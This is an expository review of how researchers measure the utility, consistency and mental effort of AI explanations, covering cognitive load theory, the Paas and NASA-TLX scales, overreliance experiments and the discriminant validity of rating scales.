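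The second study, *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), compared two ways of explaining a whole model. One gave each attribute a weight to multiply it by, and the other was a tree of if-then rules. The 340 participants predicted the AI's decisions and tried to reverse them by changing a single attribute. They did worse at reversing decisions, because they had to reason backwards from the outcome they wanted. Rules were harder to recall than to read, so people who had used them predicted much less accurately once the rules were no longer shown. Weights helped most with wines, and rules helped most with judging whether mushrooms were edible, where the attributes combined in more complex ways. The result of comparing two kinds of explanation may therefore depend on the dataset, the prediction task and whether the explanation is still on the screen.

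## Mental effort and how it is measured

Mental effort is the mental capacity a person actually uses on a task. The concept comes from educational psychology, where researchers use it to compare teaching methods. If two groups of students do equally well on a test, the method that took less effort is probably the better one. Researchers who study explanations apply the same reasoning to readers who judge an AI's answer.

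### Cognitive load theory

The educational psychologist John Sweller introduced cognitive load theory in 1988 to explain why some material is harder to learn from. The theory is based on the limits of working memory, which holds the information a person is currently thinking about. In 1956, George Miller put the limit at about seven items. An item can be a group of facts that the person already knows as a unit, or chunk, so experts can handle more information at once than beginners.

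Intrinsic load is the demand on working memory from the material itself. It grows with the number of elements a person must consider together. To check the Ghanzi answer, a reader has to connect the town to the Kalahari and the Kalahari to its area. If the reader already knows where Ghanzi is, there is one fewer connection to make.

Extraneous load comes from how an explanation is presented. If the system shows its two supporting facts side by side, the reader can connect them almost at a glance. If it shows all the text it received, the same reasoning takes more effort because the reader has to remember the first fact while searching for the second.

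Designers can reduce extraneous load without cutting any of the argument, whereas reducing intrinsic load usually means leaving part of it out. For example, an explanation that gives only the Kalahari's area is shorter, but the reader can no longer confirm that Ghanzi is in that desert.

Sweller and others later added germane load, which comes from building lasting knowledge. Someone who uses an explanation to work out when the system tends to go wrong makes this kind of effort, which a designer may want. Researchers still disagree about whether germane load is separate from intrinsic load. A single effort rating combines all these types of load.

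### Demand, difficulty, frustration and time

Mental demand is what a task requires of a person, while mental effort is what the person puts in. A reader faced with ten Wikipedia articles may give up and guess, putting little effort into a demanding task.

Difficulty is the chance of failing. Adding up forty two-digit numbers takes effort, but most people can do it. Recalling the year of Botswana's independence is difficult for most people, but those who don't know it gain little by trying harder. Frustration is an emotion, and a slow website can cause it as easily as a confusing explanation can. Time is only a rough indicator of effort, because a person can spend a minute on a question while thinking about something else.

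Small changes in wording can turn a measure of effort into a measure of demand. In the 2022 questionnaire, participants rated the mental effort "required" to decide whether the answer was correct, which is closer to demand than to effort. A participant who accepted every answer without reading the explanations could honestly give a high rating, because deciding properly would have required a lot of work, or a low one, because simply accepting the answers required almost none.

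### The nine-point Paas scale

The 2022 item uses a scale that the Dutch educational psychologist Fred Paas introduced in a 1992 study on teaching statistics. Technical-school students practised by solving problems, studying worked solutions or completing partial ones. They rated how much mental effort they had invested, from 1 to 9. Students who had studied or completed solutions did better on new problems and reported less effort.

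The scale takes seconds to fill in and barely interrupts the task. It assumes that people can notice how much effort they are spending and put a number on it. Paas found that his students' ratings were consistent across problems, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90. Even so, a 6 from one person may not mean the same as a 6 from another, which is a particular concern in between-subject designs.

Researchers can use the scale after every task or once at the end. Tamara van Gog and colleagues found in 2012 that a single rating given at the end of a series of tasks was higher than the average of ratings given after each task. All participants in the 2022 study gave their ratings at the end, so the ratings of its systems can be compared with each other, but not directly with those from a study that collected a rating after each answer.

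### NASA-TLX

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a broader measure of workload. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published it in 1988 after research at NASA, much of it related to aviation. Participants rate six aspects of a task from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The ratings and weights below are invented for a reader who has just checked a set of answers:

| Scale | What participants rate | Rating | Weight |
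|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How mentally demanding the task was | 70 | 5 |
| Physical demand | How physically demanding it was | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How hurried or rushed the pace was | 30 | 1 |
| Performance | How successful they were, from perfect (0) to failure (100) | 40 | 3 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work for their level of performance | 60 | 4 |
| Frustration | How insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they were | 35 | 2 |

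To obtain the weights, researchers show each participant all 15 possible pairs of scales. The participant chooses the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload, and a scale's weight is the number of times they chose it. The weighted score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its weight, divided by 15:

(70 × 5 + 5 × 0 + 30 × 1 + 40 × 3 + 60 × 4 + 35 × 2) / 15 = 810 / 15 = 54

Many researchers skip the weights and report the plain average, known as raw TLX. In this example, the raw score is 240 / 6 = 40. It is lower than the weighted score partly because it counts physical demand, which is low for reading, as much as each of the other five scales. In a 2006 review of 20 years of research with NASA-TLX, Hart found that the raw score was more sensitive than the weighted score in some comparisons, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest.

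Neither score measures mental effort alone. People who feel successful give a lower number on the performance scale, so a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could lower the total just by making them confident in their verdict. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting mental demand and effort separately.

### Questionnaires with several items

Some questionnaires try to separate the kinds of load. Jimmie Leppink and colleagues published one in 2013 with ten statements that students rate from 0 to 10 after a statistics lecture. Three are about how complex the material was (intrinsic load), three about how unclear or ineffective the instruction was (extraneous load), and four about how much the lecture improved their understanding (germane load). Researchers could adapt the questionnaire to AI explanations, but the statements about understanding would closely resemble the consistency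 item.

When researchers write their own items, these often have only a loose connection to mental effort. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 user studies. Twenty of them measured cognitive load, which the review defines as the cognitive effort a user has to make to achieve the task. The review counts five that used NASA-TLX, but two of these used only the effort and frustration scales, and a third used reworded statements. Nine others used their own questionnaires. The review lists these items, among others, under cognitive load:

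| Item | What it seems to measure |
|---|---|
| "The scatterplot with all patients is easy to interpret" | Clarity of one chart |
| "Explanations are easily understandable." | Perceived understanding |
| "Using RadiologyAI took too much time." | Time |
| "Was the user interface easy or frustrating to use?" | Usability and frustration |
| "Was the AI system overwhelming or not?" | Demand, or an emotional reaction to it |
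| "I think that most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly" | How fast other people would learn |

The review also lists the first two items as measures of how well people understand an explanation. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues sorted items by their content, regardless of what the original researchers had called them, so they may be responsible for some of the looseness. Even so, researchers couldn't tell whether a better score on either item meant that the explanation took less effort or that people understood it better.

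### Response times, second tasks and eye measures

Response time is easy to record and does not depend on people's opinions. But a long response time may mean that the explanation was confusing or that the reader was checking it carefully. One study in the healthcare review interprets completion time as a possible sign of engagement or effort. Designers usually want more engagement and less effort, so it is hard to say whether a longer time is better.

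Task times are easier to interpret alongside accuracy. In *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), 13 non-experts classified alerts about possible attacks on computer networks. When an AI assistant suggested which information to look at, they took 24 per cent less time and their accuracy improved by 21.1 per cent. This suggests that they probably didn't save time by checking less, although the study was small.

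Researchers can also give participants a simple second task, such as pressing a key whenever they hear a tone. People whose working memory is busy with an explanation react more slowly or miss some tones. This measures effort while it happens, without relying on self-report. However, the tones may disrupt the reading, and some participants may concentrate on them instead of the explanation.

Pupils widen slightly when people think harder. In 1966, Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty showed that people's pupils widened as they held more digits in memory. But pupils react much more strongly to light than to thought. A study that compared dark orange highlights with plain text would have to match the brightness of the two screens, or the pupils might respond to the colours. Eye trackers can also record where readers look and how often they go back and forth between sentences.

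### Combining effort with performance

Effort ratings say little about an explanation unless researchers also know how well people judged the answers. In 1993, Paas and his colleague Jeroen van Merriënboer proposed an efficiency score that combines the two:

E = (z performance − z effort) / √2

A z-score is the number of standard deviations a value is above or below the study's mean. It puts accuracy, which might be a percentage, and effort, which might be a rating from 1 to 9, on a common scale. If researchers plot each group with z effort on one axis and z performance on the other, E is the group's distance from the diagonal line where the two are equal, which is why the formula contains √2. E is positive when people perform better than their relative effort would suggest.

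Suppose three groups of equal size judge the same answers, but each group sees different explanations. Across all participants, mean accuracy is 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and mean effort is 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Explanation | Judged correctly | Effort | z performance | z effort | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two supporting facts | 75% | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.35 |
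| None | 60% | 3.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.00 |
| All the text | 75% | 6.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.35 |

The group shown the two supporting facts has the best score, as it should, because it judged answers as well as the group shown the full text and with less effort. But the group shown no explanation also scores better than the full-text group, even though the share of answers it judged correctly was 15 percentage points lower. People in that group may have guessed, which takes little effort.

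This happens because the formula gives effort and performance equal weight. That may be reasonable for someone checking trivia, but for a doctor checking a diagnosis, one standard deviation of accuracy is surely worth more than one of effort. The score, E, is also relative to the other groups in the same study, so its values can't be compared across studies. It is safest to report accuracy and effort next to E.

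### Length, new concepts and curves

Several researchers have studied which features of an explanation require mental effort. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), participants used sets of rules to work out which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens. The aliens were imaginary so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. One rule might be that an alien wants dairy products or vegetables when it is grumpy and the weather is rainy.

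The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and kept only those who passed the practice questions, which left between 52 and 70 per experiment. They varied the number and length of the rules, the number of new concepts (combinations of conditions that came up repeatedly in the rules), and how often the same condition appeared in different rules.

Each extra rule added about one second to the response time, and each new concept added about six. Repeating conditions had no statistically significant effect. Participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer to respond when the rules used named concepts, defined separately, than when each rule spelled out its conditions. This is surprising because names make the rules shorter, but readers then have to go back and forth between a rule and the definitions.

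The evidence that length has an effect is less consistent than the evidence that new concepts do. Lage and colleagues write that the number of rules had a statistically significant effect only for foods, but their results table shows stronger evidence for medicines than for foods.

People's ratings of how hard the explanations were to use largely followed their response times. This gives some support to self-reports, but the participants were crowd workers on a fixed payment, so slow questions also lowered their hourly pay and may have annoyed them for that reason. None of the changes to the explanations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy first and speed second, so they probably compensated for harder explanations by taking longer. A study that measured only accuracy would have missed the added difficulty.

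Participants also took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to use the rules to decide whether a change in the situation would affect a recommendation than to predict a recommendation. The same explanation can therefore be easy to use for one purpose and hard to use for another, which is another reason to ask about each purpose separately, as *Less or More* did.

COGAM, a method that Ashraf Abdul and colleagues published in 2020, uses an estimate of mental effort to design explanations. It applies to models that add up one curve for each attribute. A model of house prices might have one curve for floor area and another for the building's age. The researchers estimated the effort of reading each chart by counting its visual chunks, which are more numerous in curvier lines, and calibrated these counts against people's reading times. COGAM combines smoother curves with straight lines to reach a chosen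 balance between effort and the model's accuracy. The researchers found that it could reduce effort without making the model less accurate.

*Incremental XAI* (2024) objects that methods like this optimise one explanation at a time and neglect people's ability to build up knowledge. A reader who has seen the curve for floor area ten times no longer needs a simpler one. The paper also warns that oversimplified explanations reduce trust. But longer explanations have risks too, as Schröppel suspected with the structured traces.

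### Low effort with and without checking

A low effort rating can mean that the explanation made checking easy or that the reader did not check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 people that help to separate these possibilities, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the task, many people will just accept the AI's answer.

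Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was the path to that exit, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The main outcome was overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

In the first experiment, the researchers varied maze size. Compared with the suggestion alone, a highlighted path measurably reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Small mazes are so easy to solve that the path saves little work, while in the largest ones, following the path is far easier than searching for a route.

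The second experiment varied how much effort it took to use the explanation. Some participants received the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace it through the maze. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people with highlighted paths, and about as many as people with no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the highlighting, so the difference fits the idea of extraneous load well.

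In the third experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Each saw only three wrong suggestions, but the contrast with the other groups was large. Their effort ratings might have been the same as those of people who saw no explanation, because both groups could respond with very little effort, one by rejecting the AI's answer and the other by accepting it.

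The fourth experiment varied the benefit instead, and participants overrelied on the AI less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Effort ratings from poorly paid participants may therefore be low partly because they had too little incentive to check the AI's answers.

The experiments support Fok and Weld's maze example, but the explanations were ideal because anyone who followed the path would find the error. A language model's argument for a wrong answer may have no flaw that readers can see. Making the argument shorter or clearer would reduce the effort of reading it without making the answer easier to check.

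### Putting a price on an explanation

For their fifth experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues adapted effort discounting, a method from behavioural economics that estimates how much money people will give up to avoid mental work. This lets researchers study effort through people's choices as well as their ratings.

Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and solving it with an explanation as well, for fewer credits. The first offer for the version with the explanation was 50 credits. Each choice determined the next offer:

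- If they chose to do without the explanation, the next offer was halfway between the current offer and 100.
- If they chose the explanation, the next offer was halfway between the current offer and the previous one.

Someone who turned down 50 credits would be offered 75, and then 87.5 after refusing again. If they accepted 87.5, the next offer would be 81.25. The final offer, after five choices, is an estimate of the point at which the person finds both options equally attractive. If that offer is 80 credits, the explanation is worth 100 − 80 = 20 credits to them.

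The rule as printed sets too low a price for people who value explanations highly. The offer before the first offer counts as zero, so someone who always chose the explanation would see the offer fall from 50 to 25 and then rise to 37.5. Their final price would be about 67 credits even if they would have paid 90.

On average, participants gave up 17 credits more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one (95 per cent interval 5 to 29). In medium mazes, they gave up 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions (10 to 28). Since 100 credits were worth ten cents, the highlighted path was worth about 1.9 cents more per maze than the written directions.

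Participants earned credits only for correct answers, so these prices may reflect a better chance of being right as well as saved effort. Suppose someone expects to solve 60 per cent of mazes without the explanation and 80 per cent with it. They would average 60 credits per maze either way if a correct answer earned 100 credits without the explanation and 75 with it. They would therefore pay 25 credits for the explanation even if it saved them no effort. To isolate effort, researchers could pay for each maze regardless of the answer, although participants would then have less reason to try.

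### Designs that make people think

If people often save effort by not checking the AI's recommendations, a designer may want them to put in more effort. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface changes that push people to think analytically, with 199 participants. One made people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only on request.

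The forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone. But people performed best with the designs they trusted and preferred least, so a researcher who chose an interface by its ratings for ease or preference could choose one that leads to more errors.

People with a high need for cognition, the personality trait of enjoying demanding thinking, benefited most from the extra effort. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the forcing functions also made people less likely to follow correct recommendations, so some of the reduction in overreliance may have come from a general reluctance to accept advice. *Incremental XAI* adds that prompting people to think does not guarantee a deep understanding or make the explanation itself less demanding.

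Less effort is better when people judge answers at least as well as before. A clearer layout or an obvious sign of an error can make this possible. If people also accept more wrong answers, lower effort is a warning sign, and a design that takes more effort may be worth using, at least where mistakes are serious.

### The effort of reading reasoning traces

Reasoning traces are often long because models write them to reach an answer, not to help a reader. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared how useful traces are for training models with how useful they are to people. They trained four small language models on different kinds of trace for questions about when events in a person's life took place. Three of the models answered most accurately when trained on traces from DeepSeek R1.

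The researchers then tested four kinds of trace with people: the original R1 traces, summaries of them, explanations that another model wrote afterwards, and traces that an algorithm wrote by picking out the relevant facts. They recruited 25 people for each kind. Each person read five questions with the relevant facts, the answer and a trace, and rated every trace. At the end, each person answered three NASA-TLX items once, on a scale from 1 to 5.

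Mental demand was 4.65 for the R1 traces, 2.92 for the explanations, 2.87 for the summaries and 2.31 for the algorithm-written traces. R1 traces also had the worst ratings for effort and frustration. But the effort ratings put the other three kinds in the opposite order, at 2.17 for the explanations, 2.39 for the summaries and 2.86 for the algorithm-written traces. Of these three, the algorithm-written traces were therefore the easiest by mental demand but the hardest by effort, and reporting only one scale would hide this disagreement.

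The groups were small, so the differences among those three may be noise. Bhambri and colleagues report only one significant difference in mental demand, between R1 traces and algorithm-written ones. They used only three of the six NASA-TLX scales, so their results can't be compared with full NASA-TLX scores.

The paper also reports its sample size inconsistently, as 100 participants in some places and 125 in another. It describes the ratings as medians, but 4.65 can't be the median of 25 whole-number ratings, which is always a whole number, and it can't be their mean either. The large gap between R1 traces and algorithm-written ones is plausible, but the exact values are doubtful.

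The participants did not have to decide whether the answers were correct, so their ratings reflect only the effort of reading and rating traces.

The algorithm-written traces also received the highest rating, 4.86 out of 5, for helping people understand why the model had reached its conclusion. The instructions described each trace as a step-by-step explanation of how the model had arrived at its answer, but an algorithm, not a model, had assembled the steps from the facts in the text.

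## Whether the three measures capture different things

Utility, consistency and mental effort are different ideas, but people may not rate them differently. Participants who like a system could give it good marks on all three. The best evidence that they do make distinctions comes from the 2022 study, in which Schuff and colleagues built systems by pairing correct or random answers with correct or random supporting facts.

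### Right and random answers, right and random facts

| Answers | Supporting facts | Utility (1–7) | Consistency (1–7) | Mental effort (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Random | Right | 5.4 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Right | Random | 2.4 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Random | Random | 2.9 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| Real system (FE2H on ALBERT) | Real system | 6.2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |

A random answer was a stretch of the source text with as many words as the right answer. A system that answers this way might respond to a question about the area of the desert around Ghanzi with "cattle farming" and show the two correct facts about the Kalahari. Those facts have utility because readers can find the desert's area in them and confidently reject the answer. But the facts don't lead to "cattle farming", so readers learn nothing about how the system arrived at it. The same explanations could therefore get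 5.4 for utility and 2.1 for consistency.

The system that paired right answers with random facts did badly on all three measures. If "900,000 km²" appears next to two sentences about a footballer, readers can't tell whether to accept it or where it came from. This system's mental effort rating of 7.8 was the highest of the 15 systems. The answers looked plausible, so people couldn't dismiss them, and the instructions didn't allow an internet search. Random answers with random facts took less effort, perhaps because many of those answers didn't fit the question.

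When the answer shown was right, replacing random facts with the right ones raised both utility and consistency by 3.8 points. When the answer was random, the same change raised utility by 2.5 points but slightly lowered consistency. Utility therefore depended mainly on whether the facts contained the relevant evidence, and consistency on whether that evidence led to the answer shown. A general like or dislike of the system would have moved both ratings in the same direction.

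Only five people rated each system, but the same five gave both the 5.4 and the 2.1, so the gap can't be due to one group being more generous than another. The effort ratings are less certain, because the system that was always right got 5.6 and the real system got 4.0, even though the real system made mistakes and showed about as many sentences. If chance can produce a gap of 1.6 points in the wrong direction, the 2.2-point gap between 5.6 and 7.8 is only moderately strong evidence.

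### How closely the ratings move together

Across the 15 system averages that Schuff and colleagues report, utility and consistency correlate at about 0.83. Without the system that paired random answers with correct facts, the correlation is about 0.98. Almost all the evidence that people distinguish utility from consistency therefore comes from that one artificial system.

The ratings of the ten real systems don't establish whether the measures capture different things. Average utility and consistency ratings correlate at about 0.85, but the correlation falls to about 0.60 without DecompRC, which has the lowest ratings on both. The other nine systems have such similar ratings that small differences between participants could easily change their order.

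Mental effort seems more distinct. Its correlation with utility is about −0.66 across all 15 systems, but only −0.31 if we exclude the system that gave right answers with random facts. Each system's average effort comes from just five ratings, so the weak correlation may partly reflect noise.

Even a correlation of 0.98 would not prove that utility and consistency are the same, just as height and weight are different measures although taller people tend to be heavier. A real system that is good at finding the relevant sentences will usually also answer correctly from them, which helps readers both check the answer and see where it came from. The two ratings would then rise and fall together because of how the systems work, even if participants fully understood the difference.

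### What the factor analysis can support

Schuff and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables, or factors, that could account for the correlations among many measures. A loading is the correlation between a measure and a factor. Consistency (0.79), usability (0.74) and utility (0.63) all loaded mainly on the same factor. The square of a loading is the share of a measure's variation that the factor accounts for, about 62 per cent for consistency and 40 per cent for utility.

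Schuff and colleagues used a method that keeps the factors uncorrelated, so the loadings on the shared factor alone imply a correlation between utility and consistency of 0.79 × 0.63, or about 0.50. The two ratings clearly have something in common, but with a loading of 0.63, utility could also measure something else.

The common factor also includes three automatic scores: joint recall (0.64), LocA (0.56) and joint precision (0.53). Schuff and colleagues call the factor diffuse and hard to interpret, and conclude that their measures of explanation quality don't form distinguishable groups. Earlier in the paper, they argue that explanation quality has several dimensions that can be independent of each other. The factor analysis doesn't support that argument, but it is too weak to refute it.

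The choice of four factors is weakly supported. Schuff and colleagues applied 14 methods for choosing the number of factors, and four was the most common result, but only four methods gave it. With more factors, utility and consistency might have loaded on separate ones. The small amount of data is another weakness. The analysis covered 20 measures, and Schuff and colleagues don't report whether the cases were systems or participants. If they were systems, there were only 15 cases, fewer than the number of measures, and adding one more system could change the loadings greatly. If they were participants, there were 75 cases, but the participants had seen only 15 systems between them.

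Mental effort is not among the 20 measures with published loadings, so the factor analysis provides no evidence on whether it is separate from utility and consistency.

### A general impression of the system

The common factor could be a participant's general impression of the system. Psychologists call this a halo effect, a term from Edward Thorndike, who found in 1920 that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were implausibly similar. A participant who finds a system impressive might likewise rate its explanations 6 on every question without thinking much about how the questions differ. In the 2022 study, usability correlates with consistency at about 0.97 across the 15 systems, even though none of the usability items mentions explanations.

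The fake-review study in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* tested for this kind of overlap. For each of six reviews, 166 participants compared a written explanation with one that highlighted words. They rated which was better on six constructs, including understandability, decision support and cognitive load. The researchers then checked for discriminant validity, which means that measures of different constructs are not too closely related.

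One of their tests was the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT:

HTMT = average correlation between items of scales A and B / √(average correlation within A × average correlation within B)

Suppose the items for trust correlate with each other at 0.72 on average, and those for decision support at 0.74. If trust items correlate with decision-support items at 0.70, the ratio is 0.70 / √(0.72 × 0.74), or about 0.96. Items would then correlate almost as strongly across the two scales as within them. Researchers usually want a ratio below 0.85 or 0.90.

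The ratio was 0.99 for satisfaction and understandability. It was 0.95 for decision support and understandability, the two of the six constructs closest to utility and consistency. Each scale was reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.71 and 0.88, so reliable scales can still fail to measure different things. The researchers suggest a halo effect and treat differences between their constructs as provisional.

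Cognitive load was the exception, correlating with the other five scales at only 0.21 to 0.35, which is the best evidence that people rate effort separately. However, a higher answer on the cognitive load items was worse, so the researchers reversed those scores. Participants who ticked the same side of the scale on every item would therefore have made load look more distinct than it was. The comparison format may also have raised the correlations among the other scales, since people who clearly preferred one explanation could favour it on every question.

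Hase and Bansal provide a counterexample to the idea that a general impression determines ratings. Their participants rated how well explanations showed the system's reasons, and the ratings did not differ between the model's right and wrong predictions. If a general impression had determined the ratings, they should have been lower when the model was wrong. However, these participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and the question was explicitly about the system's reasons. Crowd workers who answer several similar questions in a row may not distinguish between them as well.

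### Ratings when the AI's answer is wrong

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) tested how much the correctness of an answer affects ratings of its explanation. The researchers first had 40 people answer questions about short encyclopedia passages and explain their answers by highlighting the passage or writing in their own words. Of the 82 written explanations, 60 just copied, paraphrased or pointed to a sentence in the passage. Only six clarified something or compared the answer with an alternative.

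In the main experiment, 136 other people each judged eight answers, half of them right. The researchers attributed all answers and explanations to an AI, although people had written some of them. Each participant saw one of four kinds of highlighting, one of three kinds of text, or no explanation:

- highlighting from two automatic methods, called conservative LRP and integrated gradients
- highlighting by people
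- highlighting of the answer only
- written explanations by people
- written explanations by ChatGPT
- sentences taken from the passage

Every explanation supported the answer it came with, even when the answer was wrong. After each answer, participants rated the explanation's quality, how helpful it was for judging correctness (a question adapted from Schuff and colleagues), and their own mental effort on the nine-point Paas scale. Unlike the 2022 study, this one therefore had a separate effort rating for each answer.

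The following test statistics (χ²) show how strong the evidence is that each factor affected the ratings:

| Explanation | Rating | Answer right or wrong | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | Quality | 100.73 | 5.08 |
| Highlighting | Helpfulness | 73.62 | 14.80 |
| Highlighting | Mental effort | 38.47 | 5.05 |
| Text | Quality | 47.55 | 0.31 |
| Text | Helpfulness | 44.76 | 0.15 |
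| Text | Mental effort | 38.19 | 3.01 |

Correct answers led to higher ratings for quality and helpfulness and lower ratings for effort, all with strong statistical support. The kind of explanation had a significant overall effect only on ratings of how helpful the highlighting was. Highlighting done by people scored 1.2 points higher on the five-point scale than highlighting from integrated gradients.

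The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Every participant saw both right and wrong answers but only one kind of explanation, so differences between people obscured the effect of the kind of explanation more than the effect of correctness. With about 15 people per kind of explanation, the experiment could also have missed moderate effects.

### Whether correctness should affect a utility rating

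A rating that depends so much on the AI's answer may measure something other than utility. Utility includes help with rejecting wrong answers, so a good measure of it should not automatically fall when the AI is wrong.

But the explanations in this experiment may really have been less useful when the AI was wrong, in which case the lower helpfulness ratings were accurate. Those explanations argued for the wrong answer, and participants accepted 48 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 95 per cent of right ones. The constructed systems support this interpretation. Their explanations contained correct facts that contradicted their random answers, and utility was still 5.4. Wrong answers need not lower utility ratings much if the explanation helps people notice the error.

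*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* also found, less reassuringly, that participants who gave higher helpfulness ratings judged fewer answers correctly, with a correlation of −0.26. This may be due more to the mix of answers than to the rating question, because half the answers were wrong, which gave suspicious participants an advantage. With a more accurate AI, the correlation could disappear or reverse. Still, it shows that the ratings were not a good measure of how much the explanations had helped each participant.

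The researchers suspect that people rate an explanation by whether it resembles the one they would have given, a tendency they call explanation confirmation bias. This fits the finding that highlighting by people got higher quality ratings than highlighting by integrated gradients only when the answer was right. A participant who had already found the right answer in the passage would have expected certain words to be highlighted, and people were more likely than integrated gradients to highlight them.

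One way to test whether utility ratings measure help or agreement with the answer is to take explanations of wrong answers and compare the ratings from participants who accepted the answer with those from participants who rejected it. Participants who used an explanation to reject a wrong answer should rate it highly if they are rating how much it helped. If they are rating agreement, the high ratings should come from those who accepted the answer.

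It is less of a problem if mental effort depends on whether the answer is correct, because a wrong answer can actually take more effort to judge. A reader can stop after finding a sentence that confirms the answer, but one who suspects an error may have to search the rest of the passage. Researchers just have to compare explanations of equally many right and wrong answers.

### The task, the model's decisions and its errors

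If participants struggle to keep the constructs apart, researchers can at least be precise about what each one concerns. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish three things that a person may understand. They define each as a function of an input *x*, such as a question with its source text:

- the task, *f*(*x*), which gives the right answer
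- the model's decisions, *g*(*x*), which give the model's answer
- the model's errors, *z*(*x*), which is 1 if *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) and 0 otherwise

For the Ghanzi question, *f*(*x*) is 900,000 km². If the system answers with the size of the town, that answer is *g*(*x*), and *z*(*x*) is 1. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of people using explanations and found that every behavioural measure of understanding concerned one of these three functions.

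Utility concerns the model's errors, since readers have to decide whether *z*(*x*) is 0 or 1 for the answer in front of them. They can do this without knowing the right answer, for example by noticing that the figure belongs to a town and not a desert. Consistency concerns the model's decisions. Readers can already see *g*(*x*) for this question, so only questions about other inputs can test whether they understand how the system decides. Mental effort is the work of gaining understanding, not a kind of understanding itself. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave out cognitive load and subjective ratings of usefulness, so applying their scheme to the questionnaire extends their work.

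They also give a mathematical argument for why an explanation can convey a model's decisions without revealing its errors. Most methods compute an explanation from the model alone. Once a person has seen the model's answer, such an explanation adds no information about the right answer, because that answer is already the model's best guess. The explanation can help only when combined with what the person knows about the task.

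Their example is an alien who knows no human language and watches a model sort texts by topic. If the model highlights "basketball" whenever it chooses sports, the alien can learn this rule and predict the model's decisions. But the alien cannot tell whether texts that mention basketball are really about sports. For the alien, the explanations have consistency but no utility. In the opposite case, a model answers at random but its explanations state correct facts, so they have high utility and low consistency.

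The argument covers what an ideal reader could work out from all the available information, but real readers have limited time. Supporting facts can help them just by pointing to the right sentence among ten articles.

Chen and colleagues also tested how people's expectations affect their use of explanations. Participants used a person's age and education to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a simulated model that highlighted one of these attributes. One group of 106 participants saw the attributes labelled only "feature A" and "feature B", so they had no knowledge to compare with the explanation. They agreed with the model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the 136 participants who saw the real names.

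Seventy participants who saw the real names believed that education mattered more than age and that income rose with both. When the model predicted what they expected, they agreed with it 91 per cent of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 84 per cent if it highlighted age. The predictions were the same, so the explanations caused the difference. They used the explanations to judge whether the model was wrong, but their judgement depended on whether the explanation fitted their beliefs. A utility rating could reflect the same beliefs.

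### Designs that can separate the measures

To separate utility from consistency, researchers can cross right and wrong answers with explanations that do or do not support the answer shown. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* recommends a design of this kind. For the Ghanzi question, it would produce four combinations, and a careful reader should rate them as follows:

| Answer shown | Explanation shown | Utility | Consistency |
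|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the desert (right) | Facts that place Ghanzi in the Kalahari and give its area | High | High |
| Area of the desert (right) | Unrelated sentences | Low | Low |
| Size of the town (wrong) | The sentence that gives the size of the town | High | High |
| Size of the town (wrong) | Facts that place Ghanzi in the Kalahari and give its area | High | Low |

If ratings depended only on whether readers agreed with the answer, they would be high for both right answers and low for both wrong ones. If they depended on whether the explanation matched the answer, utility and consistency ratings would be the same in every row. Careful readers have a reason to rate utility and consistency differently only in the last row.

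Ratings and behaviour are most likely to diverge in the third row, because hurried readers may accept the wrong answer and still give a high utility rating. Researchers therefore also need to record the verdicts.

Neither experiment covered all four combinations. The constructed systems in the 2022 study never gave a wrong answer with an explanation that supported it, and *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* used only supporting explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes three other experiments with deliberately incorrect explanations. In one, by Morrison and others, these explanations made people worse at identifying birds. All three measured how well people performed with the AI's help, not how well they understood the AI, so they can't separate utility from consistency either.

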